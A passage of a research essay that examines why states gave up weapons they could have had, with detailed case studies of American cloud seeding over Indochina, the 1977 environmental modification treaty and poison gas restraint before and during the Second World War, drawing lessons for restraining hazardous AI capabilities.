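# Weapons states could have had and gave up, and what they imply for restraining dangerous AI capabilities

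## What counts as giving up a weapon, and how to tell why a state did it

A state forgoes a weapon when it decides not to develop, keep or use one that it could have had with reasonable effort. For example, the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam and destroyed its biological weapons. Several governments tested radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and then dropped them. Restraint is the lasting result of such decisions, whether one state holds back alone, rivals do so by tacit understanding, or governments sign a treaty. Historians and political scientists disagree about why states hold back. The reason matters to anyone who wants it to happen again, because a government that gave up a useless weapon has not shown that it would give up a useful one.

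Some of the recent interest in these decisions comes from people who study artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and developers train and run them on specialised chips that supply large amounts of processing power, or compute. These models are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that highly capable models come by default with abilities that could help someone launch a cyber, chemical or biological attack. A hazardous AI capability is anything an AI system can do that could cause mass harm if people misuse it or lose control of it. Restraint could mean halting, slowing or steering AI development. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), all three need largely the same machinery for monitoring,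 and a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Restraint may also serve a state's own interests. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who look to the nuclear age for guidance tend to draw cautious conclusions, mainly because of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

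### Four stages

A state can give up a weapon at four points. It may never develop the weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the United States never developed it. A state may develop and test a weapon but not issue it to its forces, as happened with radiological weapons. It may field a weapon but not use it, as when the main powers in Europe refrained from using poison gas against one another in the Second World War. Or it may use a weapon and then stop, as the United States did with rainmaking.

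The stage at which a state gave up a weapon affects how much we can learn from the case. If the project never got past a sketch, there are few records and nobody knows whether the weapon would have worked. We know a weapon was feasible if an army stocked it but didn't use it, and the army's reasons for holding back are easier to see. Lamberth and Scharre note that a ban may be easier to get before armed forces have come to rely on a weapon for defence.

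A state that loses a weapon through military defeat has not given it up, because it made no choice, and neither has one that signs a ban but keeps building the weapon in secret. A state can also give up only some uses of a weapon. Before ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. They gave up first use of gas but kept the right to retaliate with it.

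### Five explanations and the evidence for each

A state may have given up a weapon because a treaty bound it. The weapon may have had low military utility, meaning that it added little to the state's ability to fight or deter beyond the weapons it already had, often because a substitute (another weapon or method) did the same job well enough. The weapon may have cost too much, even if everyone expected it to work. A norm may have ruled it out. A norm is a shared belief that using or owning a weapon is wrong, which makes doing so damaging to a state's reputation or unthinkable to its officials. Or the government may have feared retaliation. Restraint rests on reciprocity when enemies each hold back because the other does, and expect any violation to be answered in kind.

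Four kinds of evidence help to choose between these explanations, and each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What officials argued internally | Timing | States outside the treaty | When circumstances changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | They turned down a useful option because of the obligation | Restraint began with the treaty or after it | They built or used the weapon | The weapon came back when the treaty lapsed |
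| Low military utility | Staff studies found little gain over existing weapons | Restraint came before any treaty | They neglected the weapon too | Interest revived when the technology improved or the substitute disappeared |
| Cost | They expected the weapon to work and balked at the price | Cancellation followed a fight over the budget | Richer states carried on | Interest revived when the price fell |
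| Norm | They thought the weapon useful and still rejected it as wrong, or feared the public reaction | Revulsion came before the decision | They held back too, or hid what they did | Restraint held even against enemies who could not retaliate |
| Fear of retaliation | They estimated what the enemy would do in return | Restraint followed the enemy's capabilities | They spared only enemies who could answer in kind | Restraint ended after an enemy's first use, or once the enemy lost the means to reply |

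Real cases seldom fit a single row, and some of the patterns are easy to misread. For instance, compliance with a treaty is poor evidence that the treaty changed what states did. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) imagines a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in the district that cut its rehearsals than elsewhere, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties that regulate harmful behaviour require only modest departures from what the parties would have done anyway. The paper calls the size of that departure the depth of cooperation.

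They also show why deep agreements are hard to reach, using a model of two countries that would each set tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper cuts need the threat of heavier punishment. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent. These figures do not carry over to weapons, but the question of what a state would have built or used without a treaty still applies.

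If restraint came first, the treaty cannot have been its original cause, though it may have made the restraint last. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, this almost always led the other to violate them too. Treaties often helped governments agree on what they were refraining from, and in democracies domestic institutions could make compliance somewhat more durable. Scharre and Lamberth's longer paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), concludes that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. Air forces bombed undefended cities in the Second World War in breach of binding law, while the Cold War superpowers showed restraint over neutron bombs without any agreement.

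To tell whether a norm or fear of retaliation restrained a state, we need cases in which the enemy could not retaliate in kind. For gas, Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* lists the Korean and Vietnam wars, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. For nuclear weapons, it cites the first ten years after 1945, when the United States had a virtual monopoly but did not use the bomb in crises over Berlin, Korea and Dien Bien Phu. Price and Tannenwald do not reject deterrence as an explanation, but they ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which were also horribly destructive. They answer that politicians and lawyers had already set gas apart as a weapon that states should not use.

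Fear of retaliation explains other cases better. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, but never against powers that could retaliate with it, and Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who had no means of doing so. The norm evidently restrained some governments and not others, so we have to apply the test to each state separately.

It is also unclear how strongly the public shares such norms. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use largely by military utility. This is better evidence about voters than about the officials who make the decision, but voters can influence those officials. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro lists a leader's fear of losing political support at home and abroad among the motives for restraint,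 and that fear would be weaker if the public were indifferent.

Sometimes a weapon stays unused because no occasion for it arises. Tannenwald warns in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the causes of "non-events" are hard to establish. The major powers also fought no conventional wars with one another after 1945, so a general reluctance to go to war could explain why they didn't use nuclear weapons against each other, as could a nuclear taboo or successful deterrence. Smaller wars against enemies without nuclear weapons are more informative, because a government had an occasion to use the bomb and less reason to fear retaliation.

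### Disputes over what was feasible

A state can give up only a weapon it could have had, and whether it could have had it is often disputed. Officials who have just cancelled a programme have good reason to call it hopeless, and historians who know that the weapon was never built may believe them. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, describes this mistake in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People assume that the state would have raced to build the technology if it had seen any chance of success, so they miss the cases in which it held back because of risk, expense or moral doubt. A staff study written before the decision is therefore better evidence than a memoir written afterwards, though even the study shows only what officials believed, and they may have been wrong.

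Low utility can also be a result of restraint. Most weapons have drawbacks at first, and armed forces refine them until they find a use for them. An article from the American Legion (2013), the US veterans' organisation, notes that chemical weapons never finished this process. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review of three cases by the research group AI Impacts, gives a similar civilian example, in which opposition to nuclear power stations meant that fewer were built, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the stations stayed expensive. Someone who looked only at the final price would think cost had been the obstacle all along.

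The reason armies do without gas is still disputed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a series on a military history blog, holds that gas, like zeppelin bombers, does not work within modern tactical systems. Price and Tannenwald answer this kind of claim by pointing out that military establishments assessed gas favourably on many occasions, and that it would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands. Both views can be partly right, since a weapon may be of little use to a fast-moving army but very useful against dug-in defenders. A claim that a weapon is useless therefore needs to specify the period and the opponent.

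### Maas's survey and the trouble with counting

Maas has been compiling a list of technologies, not only weapons, that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt. In an online comment, Maas said the list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. The examples in the Verfassungsblog essay range from a Soviet precursor of the internet to French hovertrains, and the reasons include expense, redundancy, doubts about viability, bureaucratic infighting, public pressure and treaty commitments.

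Maas argues that even a long list of weapons that states gave up is probably incomplete. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties more readily than proposals that nobody built. Some decisions left no public record, and some technologies are so absent today that nobody suspects they were ever serious options.

One objection is that many of the candidates were simply bad technology. Readers of the essay pointed to the electric car, which Maas says lost ground in the United States after the 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. A likelier cause seems to be that batteries could not match a petrol engine until lithium-ion cells arrived. The objection has less force against nuclear weapons, which clearly work, yet states abandoned most of the some 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered. The undercount does not help either side much, because worthless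 ideas vanish from the record as easily as promising ones, and the missing cases could be mostly worthless. Calculating a rate of restraint would also require a matching list of the tempting projects that states carried through.

AI Impacts applies a stricter filter in its collection of "resisted technological temptations", part of *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. A case qualifies only if the decision-maker passed up a strong incentive because of concerns about harm that would not soon fall on them, such as ethical objections or risks to distant people. Fear of retaliation or a tight budget would not normally qualify. The group has investigated three cases that pass, none of them a weapon: geoengineering to cool the climate, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and landmines only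 as plausible cases it has not yet examined. Its main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted, because the benefits of, say, a cooler climate would have been spread so widely that no single actor could capture them. This doubt applies less to weapons, since the state that builds one usually gets the advantage.

Classifying a case still takes judgement. Maas attributes the end of Project Excalibur, an American scheme for missile defence in space, to worries about risk and to treaty commitments. AI Impacts leaves it off its list of resisted temptations and puts it, without having investigated it, among cases where self-interest led people not to pursue a technology.

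### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth examine the record in terms of arms control, which they define to include tacit understandings as well as treaties. They count arms control as successful only if it actually restrains what states do. Drawing on earlier lists of criteria by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, they group the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high.

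Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. The value is high if the weapon is effective, does something no other weapon can, or wins battles outright. A weapon may seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it cannot spare civilians, or because it threatens to upset a political order or a military balance. Each government in effect weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to deny it to its enemies. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet the states that have them keep them, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to military value. They do not claim that states give up only useless weapons. Most states have refrained from using gas even though it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows troops down and worsens their aim.

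Feasibility depends on four things:

- **Clarity.** States need to know exactly what they are refraining from. "No gas" is a line that everyone can see, and complete bans have generally lasted better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon against some targets and not others.
- **Ability to comply.** Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying to spare cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.
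- **Verification**, the means by which the parties check on one another. It may take inspectors, but satellites and ordinary intelligence have sometimes been enough.
- **The number of states whose cooperation is needed.** The United States and the Soviet Union managed some very complicated missile treaties, helped by the fact that there were only two of them and that the rules applied in peacetime.

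These conditions change over time. Aircraft became more valuable after the first attempts to limit bombing, and gas became more disreputable. Successful bans also make later ones easier, as the old prohibition on poison did for modern treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

The scheme is weakest on horribleness. Scharre and Lamberth admit that states are not always logical about which weapons they condemn and which they tolerate, and they can find no clear reason why a soldier should fear a blinding laser more than a fatal bullet. If the only evidence that people found a weapon horrible is that governments banned it, horribleness can't explain the ban. The evidence has to come from what soldiers, officials or the public said earlier, while the weapon was still available.

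## Weather modification: rainmaking in Vietnam and the 1977 treaty

Rainmaking is a useful first case because American officials assessed the weapon in writing before agreeing to give it up, and the government has since declassified many of their papers. The US Air Force seeded clouds over Indochina from March 1967 to July 1972. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Environmental Modification Convention, a treaty against using the forces of nature as weapons. The flights had stopped nearly five years earlier, so the treaty did not end them, and the papers suggest that it required the American armed forces to give up little they wanted to keep.

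### Operation Popeye

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of mostly unpaved roads through Laos that turned to mud each summer monsoon. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed keeping the roads muddy for longer by seeding clouds with silver or lead iodide. The particles make supercooled droplets freeze, which releases heat, so the cloud grows faster and then falls as rain. A Navy team made 56 trial seedings over Laos that October and judged that more than 85 percent of the clouds responded. The American commander in the Pacific concluded that seeding could be a valuable tactical weapon.

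The State Department was warier. The historian John Prados recounts in *Mucking It Up on the Ho Chi Minh Trail* (The VVA Veteran, 2023) that the department approved the project, code-named Popeye, on the understanding that the flights would end if they became legally or politically controversial. The Pentagon took this condition as an attempt to kill the idea.

Most of the figures come from a secret briefing that Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster of the Pentagon gave to senators in March 1974, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in *Weather Modification* (1974). Over six rainy seasons, aircraft based in Thailand flew 2,602 sorties and released 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. Sorties peaked at 734 in 1968. Seeding over North Vietnam stopped on 1 November that year, when President Johnson halted the bombing there, and never resumed, even after the bombing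 did.

Nobody could establish how much the seeding helped. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it raised rainfall in limited areas by up to 30 percent over what forecasters expected, but the agency calculated this from the number of cartridges and the properties of the air because there were too few rain gauges. Soyster also pointed to traffic on the trail, where sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 supply movements a week in early April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June. However, the monsoon sets in during those months and would have cut the traffic anyway. One of the two sharpest weekly drops that June came when seeding was at its heaviest, and the other came during a typhoon.

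Soyster called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable" and said the flights had continued because they seemed to help and cost little. Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, told the senators that if 21 inches of rain were falling on an area and seeding added two more, a person on the ground would not know the difference. According to Prados, the North Vietnamese laid logs across the mud, and the trail never closed.

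### Anderson, Hersh and Pell

The columnist Jack Anderson broke the story in the *Washington Post* in March 1971. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, dismissed Anderson's "wild tales", according to Geographical Imaginations' history of the operation, *Popeye the Weatherman*. Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, wrote to the Pentagon for an explanation and then published the correspondence. Two months later, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, Pell and 13 other senators proposed a ban on geophysical warfare and on research into it. In April 1972 Laird told the Senate that the United States had never done anything of the kind over North Vietnam.

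On 3 July 1972 the *New York Times* published a long report by Seymour Hersh, based on interviews with unnamed officials. Hersh wrote that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had started the experiments in 1963 and that State Department officials had questioned whether they were legal. The last seeding flight took place two days after the report appeared. The timing fits the State Department's condition that the flights should end if they became controversial, but American forces were also leaving Vietnam, and nobody at the 1974 briefing explained why the operation stopped that week.

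Laird corrected the record in January 1974, writing to the Senate committee that he had only just learned of the 1967 and 1968 flights over North Vietnam. In the secret briefing, a Pentagon general had told Pell that the operation was entirely the Defense Department's, but *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia*, an internal CIA note released in 2017, records that the agency had tried rainmaking there too. It had also experimented with making mud, and in one case a road slid into a valley.

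The secrecy kept the facts from people whose job was to judge the weapon. Doolin first heard of the programme from Anderson's column, and when he asked about it, colleagues told him not to pursue it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the government on treaties, knew nothing about the programme. When an interagency panel studied weather modification in 1972, it asked the Pentagon what had happened in Southeast Asia, and the Pentagon refused to say.

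Pell worried less about rainmaking itself than about the weapons that might follow it. The senator asked the Pentagon's witnesses what else would come out of "that Pandora's box", and mentioned steered hurricanes and artificial earthquakes. In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for Pell's resolution, which urged the government to negotiate a treaty against all such weapons, including research on them. The pressure continued, and Moïse's *Vietnam War Bibliography* (2003) lists congressional hearings on weather warfare in 1972, 1974, 1975, 1976 and 1978.

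### What the Pentagon thought the weapon was worth

The government had nearly settled the matter before Hersh's report. In February 1972 a committee of senior officials from several departments told President Nixon that the United States would have to keep its military options open if weather modification proved essential to national security. If it was only occasionally useful, most members wanted to consider proposing a ban. The Defense Department disagreed, and in May Nixon put off the decision.

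By the autumn of 1973 the State Department thought the delay was indefensible. Herman Pollack, its director of scientific affairs, had argued against Pell's first resolution at the 1972 hearings, partly because nobody could be sure of verifying a treaty. But in *Fulbright Letter—Pell Resolution*, he advised Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that this position was no longer credible. One reason was the department's conclusion that physical constraints "severely limited" the military value of weather modification. Kissinger, who was also the president's national security adviser, ordered a study.

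The Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity* found that the state of the art was "minimal" even for fog and rain, the two areas where knowledge was most advanced. The source matters because the Pentagon had the most to lose from a ban. The department had only two weather programmes in operation, both for clearing fog, and nobody could alter the oceans, the earth's crust or the upper atmosphere in a controlled way. The study also listed radar bombing, infrared sensors and better landing systems as substitutes, which let forces fight in bad weather and so reduced the need to change it. It still called for further research in case another country made a breakthrough.

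In August 1974 Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff summarised the wider review that followed. In *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, he called weather modification essentially a "weapon of opportunity". A commander could use it only when trained crews, a tactical advantage to gain from rain or fog, and the right kind of clouds were all present at the same time and place. A state could pay for the crews, but the other conditions depended on luck. Guhin judged the results in Southeast Asia "limited and unquantifiable". Changing an enemy's climate looked even worse, because it might also harm the attacker's own.

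The review put forward three options:

| Option | Hostile uses it would ban | Hostile uses it would leave | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, as their first choice |
| 2 | Those with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", such as climate change, earthquakes, steered hurricanes, and continuous and extended rainmaking | Local rainmaking and fog for tactical purposes | The Office of the Secretary of Defense; acceptable to the Joint Chiefs |
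| 3 | All of these, plus rain and fog used to harass, block or damage an enemy, or to help other weapons do so | None of those the review considered | The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |

Every option left research unrestricted and let forces protect themselves from natural hazards. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, wanted no restraints but accepted that Option 2 would do "no serious damage" to the country's military posture. The review's options did not cover disturbing the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that affects radio signals. Guhin thought such disturbances might have significant military uses if anyone learned to control them. Weather was the only other category Guhin rated so highly.

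### Why the middle option won

Guhin thought the military case for keeping tactical rainmaking was not very strong, and Kissinger made the same point in a memorandum to Nixon. Both still recommended Option 2 rather than Option 3, and gave verification as the reason. Seeding a few clouds over a battlefield might leave no trace that another country could detect, but repeated or large-scale operations would be easier to notice. Option 2 banned only activities that the parties could check "within reasonable limits of error".

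This argument was weaker than it looked. Guhin acknowledged that nobody had studied detection in depth, and that there was little basis for designing detection systems because most of the techniques existed only as concepts. Option 2 also lacked the clarity that Scharre and Lamberth look for in a ban, because the parties would have to argue about what "widespread" meant. Guhin counted this ambiguity as a disadvantage. Conveniently for the White House, the position easiest to defend as verifiable was also the one the Pentagon could accept.

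In a later memorandum, Kissinger warned President Ford that opponents would accuse the United States of banning everything except "the things we know how to do and have done". He thought the problem was manageable and left room to accept a broader ban if the Soviet Union asked for one. On 15 October 1974, Ford adopted Option 2 in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* (1974).

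### From Option 2 to the treaty

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed in July 1974 to hold talks on the subject. In August, before the talks began, the Soviet government took the issue to the United Nations, and it soon presented a draft treaty much broader than anything the US government had in mind. The draft covered burning vegetation, flooding land and draining rivers, all of which armies had done for centuries. The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1974 and 1975, and on 21 August 1975 they submitted identical, much narrower drafts to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva.

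The treaty kept the American wording almost unchanged. Ford's decision referred to "long-term, widespread, or severe effects". Article I of the treaty forbids a party to harm another by manipulating the environment for military or other hostile purposes, if the manipulation has "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Because both versions use "or", any one of the three effects is enough.

Understandings that the negotiators attached to the treaty define the terms. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means a period of months or about a season, and "severe" means serious harm or disruption to people, natural or economic resources, or other assets. In January 1976, a few months before the negotiators settled these definitions, an American arms control official told senators that "long-lasting" might mean a week (Juda 1978, *Negotiating a treaty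 on environmental modification warfare*).

Other governments objected to having a threshold at all. Mexico's delegate argued that partial bans encourage states to develop whatever falls just below the limit, and gave the example of nuclear tests, which became more frequent after the partial test ban of 1963. The General Assembly nevertheless approved the text in December 1976, by 96 votes to 8 with 30 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature in May 1977 and entered into force on 5 October 1978.

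The treaty now has 78 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Ukraine. Sixteen of its 48 signatories have never ratified it. The parties met to review it in 1984 and 1992, and when the UN Secretary-General later asked whether they wanted a third conference, fewer than ten said yes.

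The treaty allows research, peaceful use, hostile use against states that have not joined, and anything that stays below all three thresholds. It is less clear than Kissinger assumed whether it would allow another Popeye. Soyster told the senators that, under ideal conditions, continuous seeding could affect an area 20 miles across, or about 800 square kilometres, which is enough to count as widespread. The campaign also aimed to keep the ground soaked beyond the normal rainy season. Causing a few showers over one road junction would probably be lawful, but a party that repeated the whole programme against another party would have trouble defending it, at least if the seeding worked well enough to cause real damage.

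### How far the ban reaches

Critics have long complained that the treaty bans only what nobody can do. The understandings list earthquakes, tsunamis, and changes in climate or ocean currents among the things it forbids. The Polish diplomat Jozef Goldblat objected in 1982 that no state would cause these for rational military purposes, because the effects would spread beyond the enemy. The American papers support the view that Washington wanted a treaty this limited. Kissinger conceded to Ford that Option 2 would rule out only techniques that were no more than theoretically possible and would have little military use even if developed.

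But other governments had to accept the treaty too, and what the American delegate, Ambassador Martin, told them in Geneva suggests a wider ban. He explained that the examples were acts that would always break the treaty, so less severe acts could break it too. Intention separates a forbidden technique from ordinary war damage. An army is manipulating the environment if it burns down a forest in order to destroy it, but not if its shells happen to start a fire. The definition in Article II covers "any technique" for changing the earth, its living things, its waters or its atmosphere through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, whether or not the technique uses advanced technology.

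In April 1976 the British delegate asked about herbicides, which American aircraft had sprayed over Vietnam. Martin replied that the treaty would ban their use as a means of destruction if the effects crossed the threshold, and that upsetting a region's ecological balance would always count as widespread. The parties adopted this reading at the 1992 review conference. Only 32 of the 55 parties at the time took part, but the General Assembly endorsed the outcome and no absent party protested. If herbicides count, other simple methods probably should too. Deliberately destroying a dam to flood another party's land could then break the treaty, so Russia may have breached it if it deliberately destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023.

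The wider reading of the treaty fits its text and negotiating record better than the narrow one, but states have not fully accepted it. At the 1992 conference, held soon after Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, delegates could not agree whether the treaty covered every low-technology method. Some held that it concerned both futuristic weapons and herbicides, a combination that Canada's delegate found inconsistent. States have rarely accused one another of violations, and complaints go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

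Even if the treaty is read to cover herbicides, the United States gave up little by signing it. Juda records that in 1975 Ford had already renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases. The treaty may therefore bind other states, or later American governments, more than it changed American practice at the time.

### Which explanation fits

Low military utility explains the American decision best. The Pentagon's own study and the interagency review both predate the commitment to a treaty, and both found that the weapon offered little and had good substitutes. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep their options but did not claim that they needed them. The flights were cheap, which was one reason they went on for so long, so cost does not explain the decision. Fear of retaliation does not explain it either, because North Vietnam had no means of retaliating with the same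 weapon, and Guhin thought that ordinary military force could counter an enemy who tried to use the weather. The treaty came too late to explain why the flights stopped. It was also what Downs and colleagues call shallow, because it required little that the United States would not have done anyway.

Rainmaking's limited military value does not fully explain why the government wanted a treaty, since it could have let the practice lapse. The pressure came from Pell, the press and scientists, and Pollack cited growing concern in Congress and universities as a reason to change policy. This looks like the beginning of a norm, although it had little to do with whether rain was a cruel weapon. Doolin said he would rather an enemy stopped him with a rainstorm than with bombs, and a law professor who testified before Pell could not see why an army may blow up soldiers but not muddy their road. People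 were more afraid of what might follow if states got used to treating the weather as a weapon. The norm and the public exposure made the government willing to renounce a weapon the armed forces could do without. There is no sign in the papers that they would have been enough if the Joint Chiefs had thought the weapon essential.

The negotiations, however, took the ban somewhat further than the review had proposed. The 1974 options left out the ionosphere, where Guhin saw some military promise, but the treaty's understandings list changes in the state of the ionosphere among the forbidden effects. Even so, no one could yet control the ionosphere, and the treaty left states free to study it.

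Governments still seed clouds, mostly to bring rain to dry regions. Civil programmes, including those of 2025 and 2026, do not in themselves strain the treaty, because it bans only military or other hostile use and encourages states to share what they learn for peaceful purposes. However, the technique is dual-use. To prove a breach, a state that suspects its neighbour of taking its rain would have to show hostile intent as well as damage. The treaty has no rules for settling cross-border disputes over civil weather modification, which Guhin wrote in 1974 might be a greater practical concern for many countries than environmental warfare.

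## Chemicals sprayed from aircraft: poison gas in the Second World War and herbicides after Vietnam

The American armed forces lost little by giving up rainmaking, but the great powers valued poison gas much more. They made and stored it for decades and several times came close to using it. By the end of the First World War, according to von Hippel (2022), a quarter of the artillery shells that the two sides fired contained chemicals. Many people expected the next war to be worse. The Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that fleets of bombers would attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and gas. Winston Churchill wrote of gas that "only the first chapter has been written of a terrible book". By the Munich crisis of September 1938, the British government had issued some 38 million gas masks to civilians. German bombers attacked Britain in 1940 but did not drop gas.

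### A treaty against first use

The Geneva Protocol came out of a 1925 conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war, France suggested banning its use instead, and Poland asked the delegates to add bacteriological weapons. The great powers had tried once before, in a treaty they signed at Washington in 1922, but *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) records that they never offered it to other states for signature. The new agreement was open to all states, and its preamble, printed in *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), declares that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned gas.

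The ban was narrow. According to *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), parties could still develop, produce and stockpile the weapons, and the Protocol had no means of verification. It bound parties only towards one another and implicitly left out civil wars. Many governments, including Britain and France, also reserved the right to retaliate with the weapons, in some cases against an enemy's allies too.

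A simple way to test whether the Geneva Protocol restrained anyone is to compare which states had ratified it with which used gas, and the two were almost unrelated. Italy had ratified it by 1928 and Ethiopia joined in 1935, so Italy was bound to comply when it attacked Ethiopia with gas. Japan had signed but not ratified, and used gas in China. Britain and Germany had ratified and did not use gas against each other, but the United States did not use it either, although the Senate had never approved the Protocol.

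### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. That December, its air force began dropping mustard gas in bombs, and it later sprayed the gas from aircraft. The Ethiopians had few aircraft, no gas of their own and hardly any masks. Benito Mussolini authorised the attacks by telegram. In early January 1936 he told his commander to suspend them during League of Nations meetings in Geneva unless they were militarily necessary, and he lifted the restriction later that month. So Mussolini did see that using gas could harm Italy diplomatically, but he was willing to pause the attacks only briefly.

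Italy faced few consequences for the spraying. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, and it lifted them in July 1936, a few days after the emperor, Haile Selassie, described the spraying to its assembly. The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, asked what guarantee Europe had if a great European nation could break its signed pledge in Africa.

Japan's gas attacks in China went on for longer. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report that American officials wrote for President Nixon, dates them to 1939–1942, but historians who have worked with Japanese army records date the first ones to 1937 and 1938. China could not retaliate with gas. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued, the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". Apart from isolated incidents, Japanese forces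 did not use gas against American or British troops. The 1969 report also lists Egypt, which between 1962 and 1967 gassed royalist forces in Yemen that could not retaliate with gas either.

### Britain: the beaches in 1940, the Ruhr in 1944

At the start of the war, British policy was to use gas only in retaliation, but some officers doubted that this would last. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, quotes a staff meeting in April 1940 at which officers foresaw a possible change "when the gloves are really off".

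France fell two months later. Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas on German troops as they landed on British beaches, arguing that with the nation's existence at stake, Britain should adopt "whatever means appear to offer the best chance of success". One of his own staff objected that if Britain broke its word, some people would wonder whether it mattered which side won. Dill withdrew his proposal. At the end of June, however, Churchill, by then prime minister, took up the same idea and saw no need to wait for the Germans to use gas first. The Royal Air Force (RAF) prepared to spray the beaches, though gas stocks were so low that Churchill demanded to know who was to blame.

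By the autumn Churchill sounded more cautious. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes a minute of 28 September in which he asked for a study of retaliation against German civilians on the largest possible scale. "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply," he wrote. Either he had changed his mind since June or he regarded an invading army as a special case. 1940 should not count as an example of restraint, because Britain had prepared to use gas first if Germany landed, and Germany never did.

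Once Britain had larger stocks of gas, Churchill threatened Germany with them. In a broadcast in May 1942, he said that if Germany used gas on the Soviet army, Britain would treat it as an attack on itself and spread gas "far and wide" over military targets in Germany. The following April, he offered Stalin another warning to Germany after a rumour from Spain that the Germans were planning a gas attack on the eastern front (telegram, Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

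After 1940, Britain came closest to using gas in the summer of 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London. On 6 July Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to study whether Britain should "drench" the cities of the Ruhr and the launching sites. He thought it absurd to bring morality into the matter, which he called "simply a question of fashion changing as she does between long and short skirts". Everybody had used gas in the previous war without complaint from the Church, he wrote, while bombing open cities had been forbidden then and was now routine.

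The chiefs replied on 26 July. According to *Churchill and gas warfare* (2013), published on the website of the British politician Julian Lewis, they left morality out, as Churchill had asked, and still advised against using gas. Their planners feared that gas would hamper the Allied armies in Normandy and bring retaliation on British cities. They accepted that Britain could drop far more gas on Germany than Germany could on Britain, but they thought the Nazi authorities could control a gassed population, whereas the British public was free to protest. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

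*Churchill's anthrax bombs*, from the same website, corrects a well-known version of this story. A 1981 BBC report alleged that Churchill had wanted to attack Germany with anthrax, but in the minute he had asked only about gas.

### Germany's nerve agents

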